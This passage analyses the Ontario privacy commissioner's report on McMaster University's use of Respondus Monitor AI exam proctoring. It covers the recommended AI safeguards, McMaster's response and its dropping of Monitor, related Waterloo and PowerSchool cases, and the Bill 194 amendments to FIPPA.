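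Costa had also objected that the casino agreement relied on a regulator's standards, which could change while the agreement stayed the same. She wanted the minimum requirements written into the contract. McMaster was arguably in a weaker position because it relied on documents that the vendor could rewrite. Respondus reserved the right to modify its 2023 data processing agreement at any time. Under the February 2024 terms, it could give notice of a material change up to fifteen days after making it, though an institution with reasonable grounds could object and generally keep the old terms until its licence ended. Kosseim did not apply Costa's objection to McMaster, but an agreement specific to Monitor could have addressed it.

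Kosseim reasoned that recordings made to detect cheating in a course have no further use once the course ends. Because some courses run for several terms, she recommended that recordings be deleted at least once a year, with confirmation from Respondus, unless McMaster asked otherwise. McMaster's retention policy would cover recordings the university needed for misconduct investigations.

Under the February 2024 terms, an institution could have Respondus delete recordings after as little as 30 days, but the shortest standard setting for names and usernames was 18 months. To delete all personal data every year, McMaster would have had to make a special request or negotiate a different term.

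McMaster had assured students that they could remove LockDown Browser from their own computers after an exam, but admitted to the IPC that it had not checked whether uninstalling the program removed all of it. In Recommendation 6, Kosseim advised the university to run tests.

The commissioner concluded that both the contract and McMaster's oversight of it were inadequate. But her analysis is almost entirely about the documents. She does not say whether McMaster had ever used its right to send Respondus audit questions, which would have been a simple way to tell how closely it supervised the company.

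### Improvement and algorithm training

Kosseim found that using McMaster students' recordings for "system improvement" was unlawful, but she did not find that Respondus had trained an algorithm on them. Training is an obvious way to improve this kind of software. Respondus acknowledges that it trains its algorithms on real data but does not specify whose, and Kosseim noted that it was unclear whether McMaster had asked.

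Two of the additional AI safeguards the commissioner recommended deal with training. Recommendation 7(f) is that McMaster prohibit Respondus from using students' personal information to train algorithms without their consent. This overlaps heavily with recommendation 2, since a company barred from using recordings to improve Monitor is also barred from using them to train it. But the separate prohibition would prevent an argument over whether training counts as improvement, and would also cover algorithms for other products.

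Recommendation 7(e) concerns the data Respondus had already used to build Monitor. Under it, McMaster should examine how the company developed the software and ensure that Respondus obtained any training data in compliance with Canadian laws and in a way consistent with Ontarians' reasonable expectations. A customer would find this difficult to verify, particularly if the data came from students at other institutions. The audit clause would not have helped much, because it covered questions about how Respondus handled McMaster's own data. McMaster's best opportunity to find out where the other data came from was before it renewed the licence, when it could still refuse to sign.

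## The recommended AI safeguards and what followed, 2024–2026

FIPPA has no rules specific to AI, and when Kosseim signed her report Ontario had no other law or binding policy on how its public sector could use AI. The provincial government was still developing its Trustworthy AI Framework. In May 2023, Kosseim and the chief commissioner of the Ontario Human Rights Commission had urged the province to finish the framework and make it binding.

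Kosseim found that McMaster could lawfully collect the recordings, but she was still worried about Monitor's intrusion into students' homes and its potential for false flags. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, she recommended "additional guardrails" because no AI legislation covered these risks. These guardrails make up recommendation 7. Two of its seven parts concern the data that Respondus used to train its algorithms, and the other five concern how McMaster chose, used and checked the software.

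McMaster could have refused most of the AI safeguards in recommendation 7 without breaking FIPPA. Kosseim separated them from her findings on the university's existing legal duties. This was fair to McMaster, but it made the safeguards the legally weakest part of the report.

### The impact assessment and consultation

In recommendation 7(a), Kosseim called for McMaster to add an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a structured questionnaire on the risks of an automated decision system, to its 2020 privacy assessment. She wanted the university to examine more closely where the training data came from and how Monitor might affect individual students, wider groups on campus and public trust in the university. Above all, she wanted it to find concrete ways to reduce the harm.

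She pointed to the tool that the Treasury Board of Canada provides for federal institutions. According to HillNotes' *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025), a federal institution rates the impact of its own system, from very low to very high, on matters such as people's rights and equality. The rating determines what the institution must do before it develops or acquires the system. The federal rules cover technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so they would cover software like Monitor, which assists an instructor's judgment without replacing it.

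McMaster is not a federal institution, so a high rating would not have obliged it to do anything. It would also have been rating itself, on a product it had already used for more than three years. An honest AIA could still have been valuable because it would have required someone at the university to ask how the algorithm worked, and Kosseim could not tell whether anyone had done so.

Under recommendation 7(b), McMaster would consult representatives of its student communities, particularly vulnerable or historically marginalized groups. Kosseim also wanted it to consult experts in privacy and human rights, and technologists who understood the algorithms. Ideally, an institution would do this before adopting an AI system and regularly afterwards, and would be willing to drop the system if the consultation went badly. But she did not specify who should choose the representatives or how McMaster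 should answer their objections, so a university could follow the recommendation without changing anything.

### A choice of in-person exams

Recommendation 7(c) would have made the most practical difference to a student who objected to Monitor. McMaster already arranged Zoom proctoring for the few dozen students a year who needed it as an academic accommodation. It told the IPC that it had received no accommodation requests for in-person proctoring in 2022–23. The lack of requests is poor evidence that students were content with the software, since a student who just didn't want an algorithm to analyse their face had no formal way to request an alternative.

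Kosseim recommended that every student be able to opt out of online proctoring and take the exam in person, depending on their circumstances and comfort with the technology. She could not make findings under human rights law, but she noted that AI tools might require accommodations related to colour, race or ethnic origin as well as disability. The recommended opt-out was close to the right to refuse that the student assembly had requested in 2021.

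An in-person exam costs money and is little use to a student who lives far from Hamilton. But unlike the other safeguards, it protects a student even if nobody discovers what is wrong with the algorithm.

### Contesting a flag

McMaster's FAQ told students "don't panic" if the software flagged them, because a human would decide which cases to pursue. It did not explain how to challenge an instructor's conclusions about a flag. The university's academic integrity policy gives an accused student a hearing, but Kosseim thought that process too burdensome to be the first opportunity to challenge those conclusions.

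Recommendation 7(d) would give students a chance, before the formal process began, to explain what had happened. If the explanation was valid, the student could have the information corrected, the flag removed, and any allegation based on it deleted from their record. Kosseim acknowledged that McMaster might already do this informally. In that case, she wanted McMaster to tell students about it in the FAQ.

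The value of such a conversation depends on whether anyone has watched the video, so McMaster's conflicting accounts of who could see it are a practical problem. A separate student guide gave a third account, that instructors saw the video only on request and if appropriate. Early in her report, Kosseim repeated McMaster's statement to the IPC that instructors could see a recording only as part of an authorized investigation, but she later described the instructor's review of the video as coming before any charge or investigation. She did not reconcile the two descriptions and still judged the level of human oversight appropriate.

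If the account given to the IPC is correct, a student and an instructor could argue over a flag for "looking away" when neither had seen the footage. Kosseim could have recommended that both be able to watch the relevant minute at the informal stage. The instructor would then have seen more of the student's recording, but a student who wanted to clear their name would probably accept that.

### Continuing checks for bias

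Under Recommendation 7(g), McMaster should watch for inappropriate uses and biased outcomes after adoption, document them, and report them to Respondus. It should also require Respondus to look for weaknesses in its own software and report them to the university.

To find out how often flags are wrong, someone has to compare them with the recordings, which McMaster had hardly ever reviewed. To find out whether the errors fall more heavily on one group, the university also needs to know which students belong to it. Classifying the whole student body by skin tone, as the Louisville researchers did with their sample, would mean collecting more sensitive data about students. Testing the software on volunteers would avoid most of this problem, but Kosseim did not suggest a method.

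### McMaster's response

In response to an earlier version of the report, McMaster made one commitment, to use the Treasury Board's tool to conduct AIAs as part of its privacy impact assessments. The commitment covered its general procedure, and Kosseim did not record a date for an assessment of Monitor. The university appears to have changed the procedure, since the site menu on its *FIPPA FAQs* lists a page called "Privacy and Algorithmic Impact Assessments".

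McMaster's six-month deadline to report back was the end of August 2024. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario later noted in its case summary that, by 1 November 2024, McMaster had implemented the recommendations to the commissioner's satisfaction, and that the commissioner had closed the file.

The one-sentence note is good evidence that the IPC was satisfied, but it does not include a completed AIA, a list of the groups McMaster consulted or the terms McMaster obtained from Respondus. If the IPC meant every recommendation, Respondus had presumably either promised in writing or signed a new agreement to stop using McMaster students' recordings for product improvement. An outside reader cannot tell which, or whether another Ontario university could get the same terms by asking.

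On 11 March 2025 the university's teaching centre, the MacPherson Institute, posted *Updates to Respondus Online Proctoring Tool* (2025), a notice that only refers readers to the provost's website. McMaster discontinued Monitor on 1 May 2025, according to the university's Respondus page, though instructors can still request LockDown Browser. McMaster gives no reason there. By then the IPC had closed its file, and none of its recommendations required McMaster to give up Monitor once the protections were in place. The order of events therefore does not show that the investigation caused the decision.

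A McMaster University help page still reproduces the paragraph on proctoring that the Senate approved in 2020, beside a note that Monitor is no longer available. McMaster stopped using that one program, but doing so did not create a rule against recording students during exams.

### The report's weight in later cases

Kosseim confined her findings on necessity to Respondus. In a blog post her office published soon after the report, she wrote that recommendations were "all I could do". She expected McMaster, which had cooperated, to take them seriously, but she thought it inadequate that she had to rely on the goodwill of public institutions. She urged the government to strengthen FIPPA and to make its own AI framework binding on the broader public sector, which includes universities.

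McMaster's compliance does not refute her complaint, because McMaster was cooperative. The University of Waterloo, also in Ontario, was less so. In February 2024 a snack machine on its campus displayed an error message that named a facial recognition application, and students complained to the IPC. The university argued that a federal law on commercial privacy applied instead of FIPPA, and that there was nothing left to investigate because it had removed the machines. It answered the IPC's questions while still disputing the IPC's jurisdiction.

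The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) rejected those arguments. The machines had captured identifiable images of people's faces, if only for milliseconds, to estimate their age and gender. The IPC applied the necessity test from the Oshawa case and found the collection unlawful. It contrasted this with the McMaster report, where it considered the test met.

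McMaster had set out to supervise exams and could explain what the recordings were for, whereas Waterloo had not known about the cameras and offered no justification for them. The IPC also defined the activity more broadly at Waterloo, as selling drinks and snacks. It asked whether a machine needed a customer's face to do that, not whether the face detection software needed one. An equally broad definition at McMaster would have made Monitor much harder to justify.

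The IPC also described the earlier finding more cautiously than Kosseim had. She had found the collection necessary both during the pandemic and after it. According to the Waterloo version, she had accepted it during the pandemic and "in other circumstances that could be justified post-pandemic". A university that wanted to rely on the McMaster report should therefore expect to explain why it needs remote proctoring now, rather than argue only that the software cannot run without the data.

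Waterloo made almost the opposite mistake to McMaster, which had assessed the risks but then accepted the vendor's standard terms. Waterloo's contract with the vending company appeared to contain all the appropriate standard clauses on personal information, but its staff had skipped the university's own risk assessment because they believed the machines would collect only payment data. Public bodies evidently need both a risk assessment and suitable contract terms, since a strict clause about personal information is little help if the buyer does not know the product has a camera.

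The McMaster investigation is less closely connected to the IPC's next major education case, which concerned PowerSchool, a student information system. In December 2024, a hacker used compromised credentials to take data from the system, and twenty Ontario school boards reported the incident. The commissioners of Ontario and Alberta investigated separately but released their findings together, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025). CP24's *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures* (2025) reports that Kosseim wrote that institutions "cannot outsource their accountability". She had said nearly the same about McMaster, but the principle predates both cases, so its repetition is not evidence that the McMaster report influenced the PowerSchool one.

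BLG's *The PowerSchool IPC report* (2025), a law firm's guide for institutions, calls the PowerSchool report the IPC's most current guidance on outsourcing systems that process personal information. A buyer would do better to start with that report for the security terms of a contract. The McMaster report is more useful on questions that a data breach does not raise, such as whether a vendor may learn from the recordings and how a person can dispute what an algorithm infers.

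*Balancing the Use of AI with Canadian Privacy Rights* (Dolny and Sinnadurai, 2025), a case comment, analyses the report alongside proposed privacy and AI legislation and draws from it a short legal framework for in-house and government lawyers considering new AI tools. The report therefore has some influence through the legal advice that cautious institutions seek, but this does little about incautious ones.

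### What Ontario law now requires

The Ontario legislature addressed part of Kosseim's complaint in November 2024 by passing Bill 194, the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act. Its amendments to FIPPA took effect on 1 July 2025, two months after McMaster stopped using Monitor.

The most direct change for universities concerns privacy impact assessments, one of which McMaster carried out voluntarily in 2020. FIPPA now requires an assessment before an institution collects personal information or substantially changes how it handles it, according to Ontario Tech's *Privacy Impact Assessment and AI System Asessment*. Ontario Tech says it normally needs one when it acquires vendor software, even if the software is free. Algoma University's *Privacy Impact Assessment* applies the duty to any new or significantly modified program that collects personal information,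 and the University of Toronto's *Service overview* makes an assessment part of every vendor and application review. Waterloo's staff could not now lawfully skip an assessment for a machine with a camera, though they might still do so if they did not know about the camera.

The Commissioner also gained greater enforcement powers from 1 July, according to News Minimalist's *Ontario smart vending machines excessively collected personal data*, a summary of a CTV News story. The amended FIPPA allows the Commissioner to order an institution to stop or change a practice that breaks the Act's privacy rules. Kosseim could only advise McMaster to obtain an undertaking, but the Commissioner could now order a university to stop letting a vendor use exam recordings without consent.

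Bill 194 also created a separate statute on digital security that deals with AI. It provides for duties to inform the public, set up an accountability framework and manage risks. But these duties apply only to the public bodies and uses of AI that regulations specify, so a student cannot demand any of the safeguards in recommendation 7 under the statute alone.

The law requires only some of what Kosseim recommended. FIPPA already required clear notice and prohibited using recordings for product improvement without consent before she made her recommendations, and the Commissioner can now enforce both duties. The amended FIPPA requires the privacy assessment, but not the AIA she also wanted. Nor does it require consultation with students, an in-person option for everyone, an informal way to contest flags or continuing checks for bias. Human rights law may require an alternative exam for some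 students, but Kosseim proposed giving every student the choice.

### Practice at other institutions

The AIA has gained some use without legislation. In *Protecting Students from AI with Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Linkletter (2024) used the McMaster report to promote the federal tool to educators in British Columbia. Linkletter described both AI proctoring and the lockdown browser as non-compliant, which overstates the result because Kosseim found that LockDown Browser collected and used students' information lawfully. At the British Columbia Institute of Technology (BCIT), where Linkletter is a librarian, a committee on educational technology requires an AIA before it will approve a proctoring system, as Linkletter reports in *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*. In its timing, BCIT's rule is stronger than McMaster's original commitment.

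Linkletter openly opposes remote proctoring. The proctoring company Proctorio sued him over criticism of its product, and the two sides settled in November 2025. The same article describes an ethical framework that the senate of Brock University, in Ontario, approved in May 2025. One example it gives of what to avoid buying is a proctoring tool that disproportionately flags students with darker skin.

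Other institutions discourage the practice or limit it. McGill's *Online proctoring* advises against online proctored exams, partly because they need a sustained internet connection that may fail. In Toronto, Seneca Polytechnic's *Important Respondus Notice* warns that Monitor can produce false positives and negatives and strongly recommends other kinds of assessment. Seneca nonetheless offers a limited number of Monitor licences. Its *Respondus LockDown Browser + Monitor* says none are left and tells instructors to remove Monitor from a test if some of their students have not yet registered.

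On 22 August 2025, less than four months after McMaster dropped Monitor, the University of Alberta announced that it had selected LockDown Browser and Monitor for remote exams (Goetz, 2025, *ExamLock End of Life*). They would replace ExamLock, the university's existing exam security service, which it planned to shut down at the end of that year.
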